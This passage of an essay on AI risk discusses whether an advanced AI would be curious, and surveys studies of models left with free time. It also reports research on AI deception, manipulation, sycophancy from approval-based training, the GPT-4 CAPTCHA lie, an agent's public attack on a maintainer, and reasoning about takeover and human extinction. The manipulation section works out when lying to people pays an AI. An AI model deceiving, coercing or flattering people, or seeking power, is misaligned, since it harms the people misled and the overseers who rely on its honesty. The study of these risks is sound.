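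### Would an AI acquire human-like curiosity?

Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superintelligent AI to investigate the world thoroughly without being curious in the way people are. They are replying to a hopeful argument that a mind that took no delight in discovery would miss vital facts, so a sufficiently intelligent AI would either have that delight or give it to itself. They agree that animals probably evolved curiosity because knowledge often proves useful in ways nobody could foresee. But delight is only one way to get a mind to investigate. An AI could notice that investigating oddities has often been useful and make a policy of it. It might always check a strange squawk from the bathroom, but check a discoloured patch of ground for buried treasure only when that took little effort.

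Such a policy could even work better than curiosity. Evolution adjusts instincts slowly, while an AI could revise its policy whenever it learned which investigations had been worthwhile. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that stories about Thor long satisfied people's curiosity about lightning, and that students often find the far more useful mathematical explanation boring.

They also doubt that an AI would add the feeling later. An AI that wants only titanium cubes has the usual reason not to change its goal, even if it correctly predicts that after the change it would enjoy discovery and never want to change back. They compare adding the feeling to taking a pill that makes people love opening car doors. Opening car doors is useful, but the pill wouldn't help people buy groceries, and they might stay in the car park opening and closing the door.

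This argument is persuasive for an AI that starts without curiosity, but less so for one that starts with it. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that a curious AI might well replace its curiosity with a more efficient calculation. But if the AI wants discovery for its own sake, it has the same reason to keep that desire as an AI that wants cubes has to keep wanting them. Yudkowsky and Soares allow for this exception, since they expect the replacement only in an AI that doesn't prefer to investigate the emotional way. So a great deal depends on which desires training gives the AI. They concede that language models may come to want some useful strategies for their own sake, as humans did, and that an AI rewarded early on for exploring at random might develop instincts and desires about finding things out. They still think it very unlikely that these would look exactly like human curiosity.

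### Do language models go looking?

Language models learn from text that curious people wrote, so they might be curious too. Molinaro and colleagues tested this with a game that 175 people had already played. Each player made 144 free choices about which of six potions to brew, guessing the recipe each time. They earned nothing extra for learning more recipes and didn't know that a test on all six would follow. On average, they brewed correctly 40% of the time during the game and 64% in the test.

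GPT-5 and Qwen3 32B did better than people during the game but worse in the test, because they exploited what they knew and kept returning to potions they had already worked out. That makes sense for a player who wants as many successful potions as possible, so the result may reflect these models' goals more than their ability to learn. Gemini 2.5 Pro, by contrast, scored almost perfectly on the six potions in the test. When Molinaro and colleagues had it reason step by step, it rotated through the potions more regularly than people did.

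Agents also fail to use helpful things they come across while working. Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026), in *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, planted complete solutions to agents' tasks in the computer environments where they worked. In one set of command-line terminal tasks, the agents came across the solution in about 80% of attempts but opened or used it in only 37–50%. In another set, made up of everyday chores such as managing email, the model gpt-oss-120b saw, in 97.5% of attempts, a notice that a certain command would return the whole solution, but it ran the command in only 0.5% of attempts.

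Some agents may have ignored the solution because using it looked like cheating. But in the terminal tasks, an agent only had to read the file to count as interested, and in most attempts some models didn't do even that. Longer reasoning helped gpt-oss-120b, which looked into the planted file in 11% of attempts at its lowest reasoning setting and 37% at its highest. Engländer and colleagues also trained two versions of another model, one on a broad range of tasks and the other only on chores like those in the test. The narrowly trained version completed more chores but tried the planted command less often. If that holds more generally, developers who train agents hard on particular jobs may be making them less curious, even though curiosity would sometimes help with those jobs.

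### What models do with free time

An assigned task may leave a model no opportunity to show curiosity, so several researchers have tried giving models no task. Kozachek and Srivastava (2026), in *Read and Ignore*, put ten models, most of them small or fairly old, into folders of invented public-service records, such as a hospital's staffing plans or a city's budget proposals. In 1,800 runs the instructions were open-ended, for example "Do what you want." The agents read the records in 97% of these runs but produced a document or set themselves a task in only 19%. Across all runs, including those with an assigned task, the agents spent 27% of their turns rereading files. In about a third of the open-ended runs the agent said that it needed an instruction, but the software gave it no way to ask for one.

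More capable models find more to do. Szeider (2025), in *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, ran six leading models of the time three times each, for ten cycles per run. At the end of each cycle, the agent wrote itself a note that started the next one. GPT-5 and o3 took up projects in all six of their runs. One o3 agent studied how ants find routes, invented a variant of a standard ant-inspired algorithm, wrote code to test it, and found four bugs by working through the code without running it. Claude Opus 4.1 turned to philosophy about its own nature in all three of its runs. Other agents experimented on themselves. A Gemini agent predicted what it would do first in the next cycle, got it wrong, and revised the experiment.

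This looks more like curiosity, but Szeider's instructions described the agent as "designed for continuous exploration" and told it to choose what to explore. *AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova and colleagues, 2026) used a more neutral prompt that gave 20 models some free time and told them to do whatever they liked. The models had a terminal and web access for up to ten turns. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro tended to make mathematical pictures, while GPT 5.4 read astronomy news. The more capable models used their tools more and covered more topics in a session.

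Wang and colleagues then tested whether such interests affect a model's choices. They first asked the models to write about anything they wanted. Another model labelled 84% of the 400 resulting essays "contemplative", and the most common themes were memory and attention. They then wrote questions that would naturally lead to this kind of writing and mixed them with real questions from the website Quora. Each model had to choose one of two questions and answer it. Nearly every model preferred the questions based on free writing to every category of real question, including requests for technical help. This is a stable tendency to choose certain subjects, and it is hard to see why a developer would have wanted it. But Wang and colleagues could not tell which stage of training produced it, because they had no access to the models from before their later training.

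Copies of a model that talk to each other often end up discussing themselves. In Asterisk's interview *Claude Finds God*, Kyle Fish of Anthropic describes setting up many open-ended conversations between copies of Claude. Nearly all of them moved quickly to consciousness and philosophy, then to escalating gratitude, and finally to something like religious bliss. Anthropic named this the "spiritual bliss" attractor state, meaning a pattern the conversations tend to settle into. The magazine Nautilus quotes Anthropic as saying that the pattern emerged in Claude Opus 4 without intentional training. Copies that could end the conversation usually did so after about seven turns, before the bliss began.

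The main topic has varied between models. Anthropic later ran 200 such conversations, of 30 turns each, for each of seven models. *Open-Ended Self-Interactions*, a summary of the results, lists consciousness as the most common topic for Claude Sonnet 4, in about 72% of conversations, while Claude Haiku 4.5 mostly talked about the conversation itself. *Section 7* of the summary lists uncertainty as the most common topic for the newer Claude Mythos Preview, at 50%. Other companies' models can also reach the blissful state. *Worldviews in Large Language Models* (2026) found that a Gemini, a DeepSeek and a Qwen model reached it within the first half of a conversation and stayed in it.

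These conversations are weak evidence of curiosity. In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, Ko and Geiping (2026) had seven models debate 20 controversial topics and found that each model, when debating itself, settled into its own pattern regardless of topic. A curious speaker's conversations would presumably vary more with the topic.

### How much does harmless free time prove?

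Almost everything these models did with their freedom was harmless. None of Szeider's agents asked for more abilities or tried to outlast its session. In *When LLMs Modify Themselves* (2026), six models could rewrite their own instructions, and none did so to pursue an explicitly negative goal. Kozachek and Srivastava found that agents tested the limits of their environment in 0.7% of turns, mostly by reasoning about software they could not load. The agents did this 60% less often in the folders of records than in a nearly empty environment, which suggests that some of it happens because they have little else to look at.

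But most of these agents had little opportunity to do harm. Szeider's agents could only store notes and send messages to the person running the experiment. An agent in a ten-turn session in a fresh computer environment also has little reason to gather resources, because it has no long project to use them for.

*OpenLife* (Masumori, Doi and colleagues, 2026) gave agents much more freedom. Six agents ran for about twelve weeks on the open internet, with lasting memories and a budget for their running costs. An agent that ran out of money was considered dead. One composed more than a thousand pieces of music, and another sold a book of its essays for $5. The researchers saw no attempts to capture resources or get around containment, although the agents had a clear reason to want money. This is the most informative of the free-time studies on that point, but it also has problems. Activity that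 the agents started themselves rose steeply after the researchers removed an instruction not to seek self-preservation or power and told the agents that they were artificial life, so it may partly reflect what they were told. None of the agents earned enough to cover its running costs, so the researchers gave them a basic income. People also watched the agents throughout and could stop any of them.

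One agent, with no hostile aim, accepted an access key from an unsolicited email and used it to run a command before checking who had sent the email. An agent that tries things to see what happens can do damage without meaning any harm, and the damage could grow with what it has access to.

### Would a curious AI protect people?

In 2023 Elon Musk, who had recently started the AI company xAI, proposed making AI safe by making it curious. *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* (2023), by the blogger Scott Alexander of Astral Codex Ten, quotes his reasoning. Musk said that a maximally curious AI trying to understand the universe would favour humanity because people are interesting: "Earth is vastly more interesting than Mars." He preferred this to programming an AI with morality, since someone would have to decide whose morality to use. He also worried that an AI trained to be good could become the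 opposite.

Alexander likes the spirit of the plan but thinks it would be bad for people if it worked. Many scientists find fruit flies interesting, and their interest is usually bad for the flies. An interested AI might make half of humanity flourish and make the other half suffer as a control group. It might learn all it wanted to know about happy people and then move on to less pleasant experiments, as scientists who built colonies of contented rats did. Or it might find that the most efficient way to study people was to dissect a few thousand and simulate the rest. Even if it wanted intelligent beings around, it might find lizard-people more interesting than humans.

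He also doubts that anyone could build such an AI. Developers can reward behaviour that looks curious, but many different goals would produce that behaviour. An AI that wants to know the position of every atom in the solar system might pass every test of curiosity by uncovering Mayan cities in the Guatemalan jungle and sending probes to Neptune's moons. Once it was powerful enough, it could reach its goal by emptying the solar system of atoms. Random noise is more complex than people by some mathematical definitions, so an AI that sought complexity might replace people with noise.

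The noisy-TV problem makes this last worry plausible, because a simple curiosity bonus can make static more rewarding than anything else. Rewarding learning progress instead would fix that, but it would strengthen another of Alexander's objections. The AI would be interested in people only while it was still getting better at predicting them.

Alexander sees little evidence of the danger of flipping. OpenAI trained ChatGPT hard against praising Hitler, and in his experience it refuses to. If the danger were real, it would also threaten Musk's plan, since a curious AI could flip into one that preferred moon dust to cities.

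Musk's best defence, I think, comes from the value of information.

Killing everyone can't be undone, and a curious AI can't know in advance which questions it will later want to ask. A scan or a simulation would contain only what the AI had thought to record, so the AI would need living people to check its models against. People also keep producing new things, such as languages and music. An AI with the rest of the solar system to build in would give up little by leaving the Earth alone.

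This is a good reply to the idea that a curious AI would quickly scan everyone and dispose of the originals. It is a much weaker argument that people would live well. The AI would have less reason to wait as its models improved, and until then it might need only a sample of humanity. It could also learn faster by experimenting on people than by watching them, because experiments can separate causes that observation can't. A purely curious AI would have no reason to prefer the gentler method unless it learned more that way. Alexander would welcome an AI that wanted to understand the universe, but not a plan that relied on that desire alone to keep people safe.

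## Why would it manipulate people instead of dealing with them honestly?

An AI that runs on a rented server can't carry a box, sign a lease or give itself permission to use more machines. It has to get a person to do these things, and it can usually do that only through words. Influence over people, like money or computing power, is therefore useful to an AI whatever it wants.

An AI that wants more electricity for a hospital can explain why, and will probably get it. But if it wants the electricity for something people would reject, the true explanation would make them refuse. A misaligned goal therefore makes dishonesty more useful, even to an AI that has nothing against telling the truth.

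### Reasons, tricks and threats

Suppose an AI runs a cold store and doesn't want the night manager to switch it off for an update over the weekend. It could show him that the update will take nine hours and the fish will spoil in six. If that is true, and the fish are its real reason, this is honest persuasion. It could lie about how long the update will take, which is deception. It could exploit his fear of losing his job, which it knows about from his late-night messages. Or it could threaten to report him for claiming overtime he didn't work, which is coercion.

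*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes rational persuasion from manipulation by how each treats the listener's ability to reason. Rational persuasion offers relevant facts and sound reasons, and works only if they hold up when the listener examines them. Manipulation bypasses that examination by exploiting biases or misrepresenting the facts. The paper treats coercion separately, because a threat removes options but leaves the victim's reasoning intact. The night manager, for example, may reason perfectly well that he had better do as the AI says. This section uses "manipulation" to cover threats too.

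Changing someone's mind isn't always manipulation. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) points out that people can benefit from changing their views for good reasons, and counts hiding the purpose of one's influence as a mark of manipulation. By that test, an AI can manipulate someone without saying anything false. For example, it might truthfully tell the manager that the fish will spoil if it is shut down, but hide that it wants to stay on because the update would change its goals.

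### What happened with the TaskRabbit worker

The most famous story of an AI manipulating someone involves a CAPTCHA, a puzzle websites use to keep out bots. As Boing Boing (2023) told it just after OpenAI released GPT-4, the model couldn't solve the puzzle, so it messaged a worker on TaskRabbit, a site for hiring people to do odd jobs. The worker jokingly asked whether it was a robot. GPT-4 reasoned that it should not reveal that it was, and replied that it had a vision impairment. The worker then gave it the answer. The historian Yuval Noah Harari later repeated the story on television as proof that AI can already manipulate people.

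The transcript from the Alignment Research Center, which ran the test, is less dramatic. Researchers had told GPT-4 to hire a human to open an account for it at a puzzle-solving service, and had given it a TaskRabbit login, a debit card and a false name, Mary Brown. GPT-4 had no working browser, so a researcher clicked and typed for it. When a CAPTCHA appeared on the login page, GPT-4 proposed giving the puzzle to another copy of itself. The researcher replaced that idea with a hint that the worker knew how to solve CAPTCHAs. The worker solved two, but the second timed out before GPT-4 submitted the answer, and the researcher stopped the test.

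Amanda Gefter makes this correction in *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (Quanta Magazine, 2026), where she notes that OpenAI's published account left out the prompts and the human help. She also argues that the excuse was unremarkable, because the internet is full of complaints about CAPTCHAs from people with poor sight, and a system that produces plausible text would naturally come up with one.

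That explains well why GPT-4 chose this particular excuse. But it still lied without being told to, although its false name somewhat invited it to pose as a person. The transcript is fair evidence that a model in 2023 would deceive a stranger to finish an assigned task, but not that it would have thought of hiring him.

### When a lie pays

The worker was a stranger whom GPT-4 would never deal with again, which made lying to him cheap. A small calculation shows how much this matters. Let the thing the AI is after be worth 1. An honest request succeeds 30% of the time, so it is worth 0.3 on average. A lie succeeds 60% of the time, but 20% of the time someone finds out, before or after it has worked, and this costs the AI a loss *L*. The lie is the better choice if

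0.6 − 0.2*L* > 0.3, which means *L* < 1.5.

So the AI should lie unless getting caught would make it lose at least one and a half times as much as it is trying to get. That loss may be close to zero with a stranger, but with someone the AI will need again, it includes everything the AI could still have got from that person.

Suppose that the AI will make a known number of such requests to the same person, who will refuse everything after catching it in a lie. At the last request, it has no later requests to put at risk, so it lies, which is worth 0.6. At the one before, it risks only that 0.6, so it lies again. Working backwards, an AI with four requests left has about 1.46 to lose from exposure and still lies. With five left, it has about 1.77 to lose, so it tells the truth. An AI that will make a thousand requests is therefore honest in the first 996 and lies in the last four. We could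 infer very little about those four from its long record of honesty. If it never knows which request will be the last, it has much more reason to remain honest.

Better detection deters lying because an AI gains from lying, on average, only when *L*, its loss if caught, is below 0.3 divided by the chance of exposure. That limit is 0.6 if people catch half of all lies and 30 if they catch one in a hundred. A more capable AI would presumably lie better, so the same penalty would deter it less.

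Even shutdown, which looks like the heaviest penalty available, takes from an AI only what it would otherwise have had. That could be a great deal if the AI has years of useful work ahead of it, or almost nothing if its developers will replace it tomorrow. *L* is also measured in units of the prize, so if the prize is control over its own off switch, losing everything the AI now has may still give an *L* below 1.5. If the AI succeeded, the people who might have punished it would also no longer be able to.

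The calculation ignores what an AI risks if people refuse an honest request. An AI that openly asks people to remove its off switch has told them something alarming about itself, and they may retrain it. This makes honesty less attractive to a misaligned AI than the figure of 0.3 suggests, though the AI could also keep quiet. The calculation also assumes that the AI doesn't mind lying. If telling a lie were itself worth −0.3 to the AI, whether or not anyone found out, even a perfectly safe lie would gain it nothing. Penalties and detection can remove the incentive to lie in a particular situation, but only an aversion to lying itself would still deter the AI when nobody could check.

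### Manipulation without a plan

An AI can also learn to manipulate people without deliberately choosing to lie, if developers train it on users' approval. If the reward in reinforcement learning is a user's thumbs-up, training will strengthen flattery and false reassurance wherever users like them, even if neither the developers nor the model intends this. A mild result is *sycophancy*, which *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) defines as the tendency to endorse a user's false belief when the prompt signals that belief.

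Training a model to please users can teach it to manipulate them. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a small model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. The model had already been through safety training and at first behaved almost entirely well. Within a few rounds it was encouraging users who wanted to take drugs or steal, because those users rated encouragement highly. In another setting, it had to book tickets with a tool that always failed. Users disliked hearing about errors and couldn't see the tool, so the model learned to tell them that the booking had gone through.

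Williams and colleagues then made only 2% of the users in the therapy-like chats gullible. The model learned to recognise these users and encourage their harmful plans, while giving everyone else sensible advice. Its scores on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity barely changed. When the researchers let the model reason before it answered, it nearly always justified the harmful advice as for the user's own good.

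The researchers also tried to fix the problem. Mixing ordinary safety examples into the training did little, even when these made up three-quarters of the data. Using a second model to filter out bad conversations worked better in some settings. In the booking task, it stopped the lies about successful bookings, but the model being trained learned to talk users out of travelling instead, for example by raising doubts about the weather. This resembles the machine in the first section that went round the book in its path, but the model need not have been looking for a way round. Training strengthened whatever behaviour still earned approval once the lies no longer counted.

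The users were simulated, and Williams and colleagues concede that one of their four settings was unrealistic. Their model was also tiny by current standards. Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026) later studied what happens when a model can't tell which users want flattery. In *Lowering the Bar for Everyone*, they trained a similarly small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on the emotional reactions of simulated users. They varied the share of users who privately wanted to hear that they had done nothing wrong, from none to half. They then gave the model 1,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were to blame. Other readers had already judged half of the posters to be at fault.

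Before training, the model cleared about 34% of the at-fault posters of blame. That figure rose by three or four points for every ten percentage points of validation-seekers in the training mix, and didn't rise when there were none. The model could tell at-fault posters from blameless ones as well as before, but it approved of more people in both groups.

Some versions of the posts ended with a request to be told directly if the poster was in the wrong, but this hardly helped. Approval of at-fault posters still rose by 11 points, compared with 13 when the posts made no request. When Zhang and colleagues let the model see during training what each user wanted, it behaved much more like the 2024 model. It approved of at least 96% of the people who said they wanted validation, whether or not they were at fault, and was stricter with the rest.

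A model exploits susceptible users if it can identify them, and otherwise becomes less candid with everybody. It doesn't need a desire for power or a theory of human weakness to do either. Zhang and colleagues also compared six publicly released models trained for empathy with their versions from before that training. Five had become more likely to tell posters who were at fault that they weren't, even when the posters asked for honesty. The comparison can't isolate the cause, because the training differed in many ways.

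### How persuasive are the models?

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) is the largest study of AI persuasion so far. In it, 19 models argued with 76,977 British adults about 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement on a 100-point scale before and after a conversation of about nine minutes. The models moved their ratings by 9.4 points on average, compared with people who had no such conversation.

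Larger models were only slightly more persuasive. Training a model with ten times the computing power made it about 1.6 points more persuasive, while two versions of GPT-4o that differed only in their later training were 3.5 points apart. Giving the model personal details about the participant added less than one point, which is surprising given how much people worry about tailored propaganda. The most persuasive strategy was to supply many facts and much evidence.

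This made the models less accurate. When researchers told a March 2025 version of GPT-4o to rely on information, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. In the most persuasive combinations of model, training and instructions, about 30% of claims were inaccurate, compared with 16% on average. But the false claims don't seem to be what persuaded people. When the researchers told one model to make things up, it made more false claims without becoming more persuasive. The inaccuracy looks more like a by-product of making many claims quickly.

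The same group then compared AI with experts in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), which reports four experiments with 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations. The human persuaders included 56 debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. The debaters chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. AI was still about 6 points more persuasive. After two four-hour sessions with a tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have said in their place, the debaters were about 4 points behind. They matched the AI only when the researchers limited it to human typing speed and messages of about 50 words. Under those limits, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37.

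In the last experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Professional fundraisers raised the average gift by about 7 pence, and Claude Opus 4.6 raised it by about 21. But five to ten months after the conversations about policy, the AI's effect on opinions had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Donors' willingness to give again had returned to normal within about four and a half months.

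Participants in these experiments could hardly tell when they were hearing falsehoods. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated with whether people felt the persuader had made things up (0.05), which suggests a low chance of being caught. But false claims were no more persuasive than true ones, so there was little to gain from lying on purpose. An AI that only wanted to shift opinions about housing policy would have no strong reason to lie or to check its facts. Lies become valuable when the truth offers no good argument, as when an AI wants people to hand over control that they would be foolish to give up, but these experiments didn't test that situation.

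They also measured ability rather than inclination, since the researchers told the models which side to argue. Akbulut and colleagues tried to separate the two in nine studies of Gemini 3 Pro with 10,101 participants in Britain, the United States and India, covering public policy, finance and health. In some conversations they told the model to use manipulative techniques. In others they gave it a hidden goal and told it not to deceive, without telling it to manipulate anyone. The model could change what people believed and did, and it used manipulative techniques when told to. But how often it used them did not consistently predict whether it succeeded, so a developer who counts manipulative phrases may misjudge how much influence a model has.

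These participants had all agreed to take part, but most people don't spend fifteen minutes arguing with a chatbot about transport policy. An AI with its own motive might also care about persuading a much smaller audience, such as its auditors, whom Hackenburg and colleagues mention.

### The agent that attacked a volunteer

In February 2026 an AI agent publicly tried to pressure Scott Shambaugh, who helps maintain matplotlib, a widely used free program for drawing charts. It apparently had no instructions to do so. As Willison (2026) recounts, the agent used an account called crabby-rathbun to submit a small change to speed up the program, and Shambaugh turned it down. The project requires a human to be involved in new contributions, and he had set this task aside for beginners to learn from. The agent replied with a link to a blog post that attacked him by name. According to 404 Media,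 the post accused him of "gatekeeping" and of rejecting the code only because an AI had written it.

The agent, which called itself MJ Rathbun, ran on OpenClaw, software that lets a language model act on its own with broad permissions. Its operator came forward anonymously a few days later and called the project a social experiment. According to The Decoder, the operator claims not to have commissioned the post or read it before publication. In Shambaugh's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, the operator describes supervising the agent with replies of five to ten words, often telling it to respond to people without asking first. The operator had also told it to blog frequently about its work.

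Outsiders cannot check this story. Shambaugh puts the chance that the agent acted on its own at 75%, that the operator directed or approved the attack at 20%, and that a person posed as an AI at 5%. He found that the agent's account was active day and night for a 59-hour stretch and that the attack came eight hours in, which supports the first explanation. The agent also later published an apology, which would be odd for someone who only wanted to cause trouble. But the operator is anonymous, has released no full activity logs, and could have sent the agent messages throughout. 404 Media also warns that people often exaggerate how independent such agents are, and that much of the supposed AI activity on Moltbook, a social network for agents, clearly came from humans.

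Even if the agent did act alone, its instructions had made an attack more likely. A file describing its personality called it a "scientific programming God" and told it not to back down if it was right, but also not to be an asshole. The agent could edit this file, and the operator claims not to know when the line about not backing down appeared. It is hard to say whether the agent attacked Shambaugh to get its code accepted or because it was acting as an aggrieved genius with a blog would, since either would explain the post. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) takes the first view and describes the post as an attempt to coerce him. The paper cites it as a real-world warning alongside its own simulations, in which models coached people to disclose confidential information, and earlier simulations in which models used blackmail.

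The attack failed to get the code accepted, and the maintainers later decided that the improvement wasn't worth having. But about a quarter of the comments Shambaugh saw took the agent's side, mostly where someone had linked directly to its post. He thinks the wider danger is that reputation keeps people honest only if others know whom to blame. An agent that nobody can trace, and that its operator can copy or restart under another name, has no reputation to lose. In the terms of the calculation, it can treat every dealing as its last. This agent's operator left it running for six days after the attack. Shambaugh wants rules that would let people identify an agent and hold its operator responsible, which would give at least the operator a reason to care about exposure.

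## Would an AI indifferent to people have reason to kill them?

An AI has reason to manipulate people only while it needs something from them. If it were strong enough, it could take what it wanted without bargaining. Like the AI that drowned the campers, it could do harm without hating anyone. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) says that whether AI will hate humanity is the wrong question. An AI that neither likes nor hates anyone is the more interesting case.

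An AI that wanted to calculate as many digits of pi as it could might kill people to get them out of the way, since they could bomb its data centres or build another AI that competes with it for electricity. It might also kill them as a side effect of building industry, which gives off heat. If industry gave off about twice as much heat as the Earth absorbs from the Sun, the surface would reach roughly the boiling point of water. That would take about 12,000 times humanity's present energy use, which is fewer than fourteen doublings.

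An AI might instead want something from people. People appear throughout an AI's training, so it could pick up a goal about them, such as having everyone approve of it, and rewire their brains to achieve that. Such an AI would not be indifferent to people, but any estimate of how many people would die should include this possibility.

### Why indifference might be enough

*But why would the AI kill us?* (Soares, 2023) considers an AI whose goals have nothing to do with people and which could achieve more with more resources. Such an AI would treat a forest as fuel. Soares recalls that burning a square metre of the living world yields about ten times the energy of a day's sunlight on the same area, but had not checked the figure for years.

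Soares argues that an AI able to collect the Sun's energy would still gain from burning the Earth's forests, as long as they yielded more energy than it spent on getting it. The gain would be small compared with the Sun's output. If his figure is right, an AI that had surrounded the Sun with solar collectors would gather, in less than a thousandth of a second, as much energy as all life on Earth contains. Surrounding the Sun would also freeze the Earth, so people would die even if the AI never touched them. On the podcast Clearer Thinking in 2025, he summed this up by saying that "we tend to die as a side effect".

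Soares also argues that people who have built one superintelligent AI could build another, which might be a serious rival to the first. He thinks the first AI would find it easier to kill people than to watch them all as they tried to evade it. A commenter on his post disagreed, arguing that several superintelligent guards for each person would use little energy compared with the person's own body. If so, an AI is most likely to kill people for its own safety when it is strong enough to kill them but not yet to guard them.

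### Bees, ants and horses

An indifferent AI might still keep people alive because they were useful. People could probably wipe out honeybees, but farmers look after them because they pollinate crops. Farmers can do this without any affection for bees, or the kind of scientific interest that might lead a curious AI to keep people around.

A popular retort is that we don't trade with ants. Grace (2023), in *We don't trade with ants*, argues that this is because we can't tell them what we want, whereas an AI could tell us what it wants. Ants could do plenty that people would pay for, such as cleaning the insides of pipes or finding leaks in walls. She estimates that a colony of a million could clean the floor of a small cafeteria for about $5 worth of sugar a day. Even a creature with no skills can be worth talking to, because it can move out of the way and save someone the trouble of killing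 it.

Thompson (2025), in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, makes a similar argument about an AI that gives no weight to human welfare and wants zinc for paperclips. Thompson argues that even if people could neither punish the AI nor escape to a rival, a patient AI would take only part of what they produce, as a sensible autocrat does, because taking too much would leave it less to take later. An AI with no long-term stake in people might still pay them in advance, since it can't steal goods that nobody has made yet.

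These arguments hold only while people produce something the AI couldn't get another way using fewer resources. Suppose a horse does $15 worth of hauling a day and eats $10 worth of hay, so its owner keeps it. Once a lorry can do the same hauling for $8, nobody will pay more than $8 for the horse's work, which is less than its hay costs. Soares points out that the number of horses fell dramatically after the car arrived, and that the remaining horses exist because some people like them.

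According to Ricardo's law of comparative advantage, two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at making everything, which gives economists reason to think that the weaker party always has something to offer. Yudkowsky (2024), in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, gives an example with hot dogs and buns in which trade saves the more productive country one hour of work out of 26 and the other country five out of 50. But the calculation assumes that both countries go on existing, so it doesn't show that a worker's output will be worth more than whatever else an AI could do with the land and sunlight that keep her alive.

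For now, AI depends on people. AI Impacts points out that AI systems run on electricity from power plants that people operate, so an AI that killed everybody today would also kill itself. *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a debate in Asterisk about when this will change, treats self-sufficiency as a requirement for AI to drive humanity extinct. To be self-sufficient, the AI would need machines that could mine quartz, make chips and mend power lines. Cotra (2026), in *Self-sufficient AI*, thinks an AI population that could survive and grow without people is plausible within five to ten years.

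As long as an AI needs people to keep it running, it has a reason to keep those people alive. It would need engineers, miners, and farmers to feed them, but probably not eight billion people. If it became self-sufficient, it would lose that reason, although people might still be worth employing for a while in jobs they could do more cheaply than machines.

### The price of leaving people alone

Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center, replied to Soares that the argument needs numbers. He guesses that killing everyone would gain an AI between a billionth and a trillionth of the resources it could eventually have. The energy in living things hardly matters. Time matters more, because an AI that kept the Earth habitable would have to build more slowly at first. He thinks the delay would be closer to a month than a year.

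A rough calculation shows that an AI would lose very little by waiting a month. If it plans to send out probes that will travel for ten billion years, leaving a month late shortens the trip by one part in 120 billion. The number of galaxies within reach grows roughly with the cube of the distance, so the AI loses about one in 40 billion of the galaxies it could have reached.

Ryan Greenblatt makes similar estimates in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025). He thinks preserving the Earth would probably take less than a billionth of the AI's long-run resources. Keeping people alive in shelters while industry wrecked the planet would take even less, and keeping them only as computer simulations of their brains might take a trillionth.

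People spend more than that on things they barely care about. A trillionth of the world's yearly income is about $100, and a billionth is about $100,000. Christiano points out that most societies would pay far more than $100 a year to protect the environment, or to respect gods that they are fairly sure don't exist. If an AI's preferences are even roughly as messy as ours, he sees no reason to be confident that it would care nothing for the civilisation that built it. But when sparing people takes so few resources, a slight preference for being rid of them could also be enough to decide what the AI does.

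Christiano puts the chance that an AI takeover would kill billions of people at about 50%, mostly for reasons other than indifference. AIs at war with each other might seize whatever people need to live, because a delay of a few days could lose them the war, even though it would hardly matter in the long run. A weak AI might carry out threats to make people back down. An AI might also want the Earth in particular, perhaps as one giant data centre, or be too impatient to wait a month. He thinks all of these are more likely than an AI killing people because it doesn't care about them at all.

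Soares replied that he was only asking what a completely indifferent AI would do. He also expects fewer wars between AIs than Christiano does, because he thinks a single AI could quickly gain a decisive lead.

### A gap for the Earth

Yudkowsky starts from an equally tiny cost and draws the opposite conclusion. If an AI surrounded the Sun with collectors, it would have to leave a gap for sunlight to reach the Earth. The Earth has a radius of about 6.4 million metres and is 150 billion metres from the Sun, so its share of the light is

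π × (6.4 × 10⁶)² ÷ (4π × (1.5 × 10¹¹)²) ≈ 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰

or about 4.5 parts in ten billion. The same share of the $170 billion fortune of Bernard Arnault, who made his money in luxury goods, is about $77. Yudkowsky's point is that Arnault won't give you $77 just because he has $170 billion.

Readers objected that Arnault does give to charity. One of them put his donations at around $100 million, a vastly larger share of his wealth than the Earth's share of sunlight. Yudkowsky replies that a gift depends on whether Arnault wants to spend money on that particular thing. If he spent $77 each on things chosen at random, he would run out of money before he had paid for three billion of them, and there are many more possible things than that. The size of the solar system also matters little. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so all eight billion of us would need 800 gigawatts, about five millionths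 of the sunlight that reaches the Earth. An AI that wanted people to live could supply that power without going into space.

This is a good answer to anyone who thinks people are safe because space is big, but not to Christiano, whose argument relies on the AI having some slight wish to spare them. People also stand out among the billions of causes an AI could take up, because they built it, appear throughout the text it learned from, and are already here. One commenter replied in the voice of a far more advanced AI, which asked why people deserved a planet when every earlier generation of AI could ask for one too. It also asked how much people had ever set aside for chimpanzees.

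In *Niceness is unnatural*, Soares argues that human kindness depends on many details of how our minds work, and that those details would be different in a very different mind. Greenblatt thinks that some concern for the wishes of existing creatures could arise easily, because it did in humans. His critics reply that he is generalising from one example. That is a fair objection, but humans are also most of the evidence anyone has about how kindness develops.

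### Does caring a little mean spending a little?

Even an AI that cared slightly about people might devote no resources to them. A commenter on Greenblatt's notes compared this to someone who values a peach at $5 and an apple at 5 cents. Unless she gets tired of peaches, she buys only peaches rather than spending 1% of her fruit budget on apples.

To see when slight concern is enough, let *x* be the share of its resources that an AI gives to people, and let *w* be how much it cares about them compared with everything else. If value simply grows in proportion to resources, the AI wants to maximise

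(1 − *x*) + *wx*

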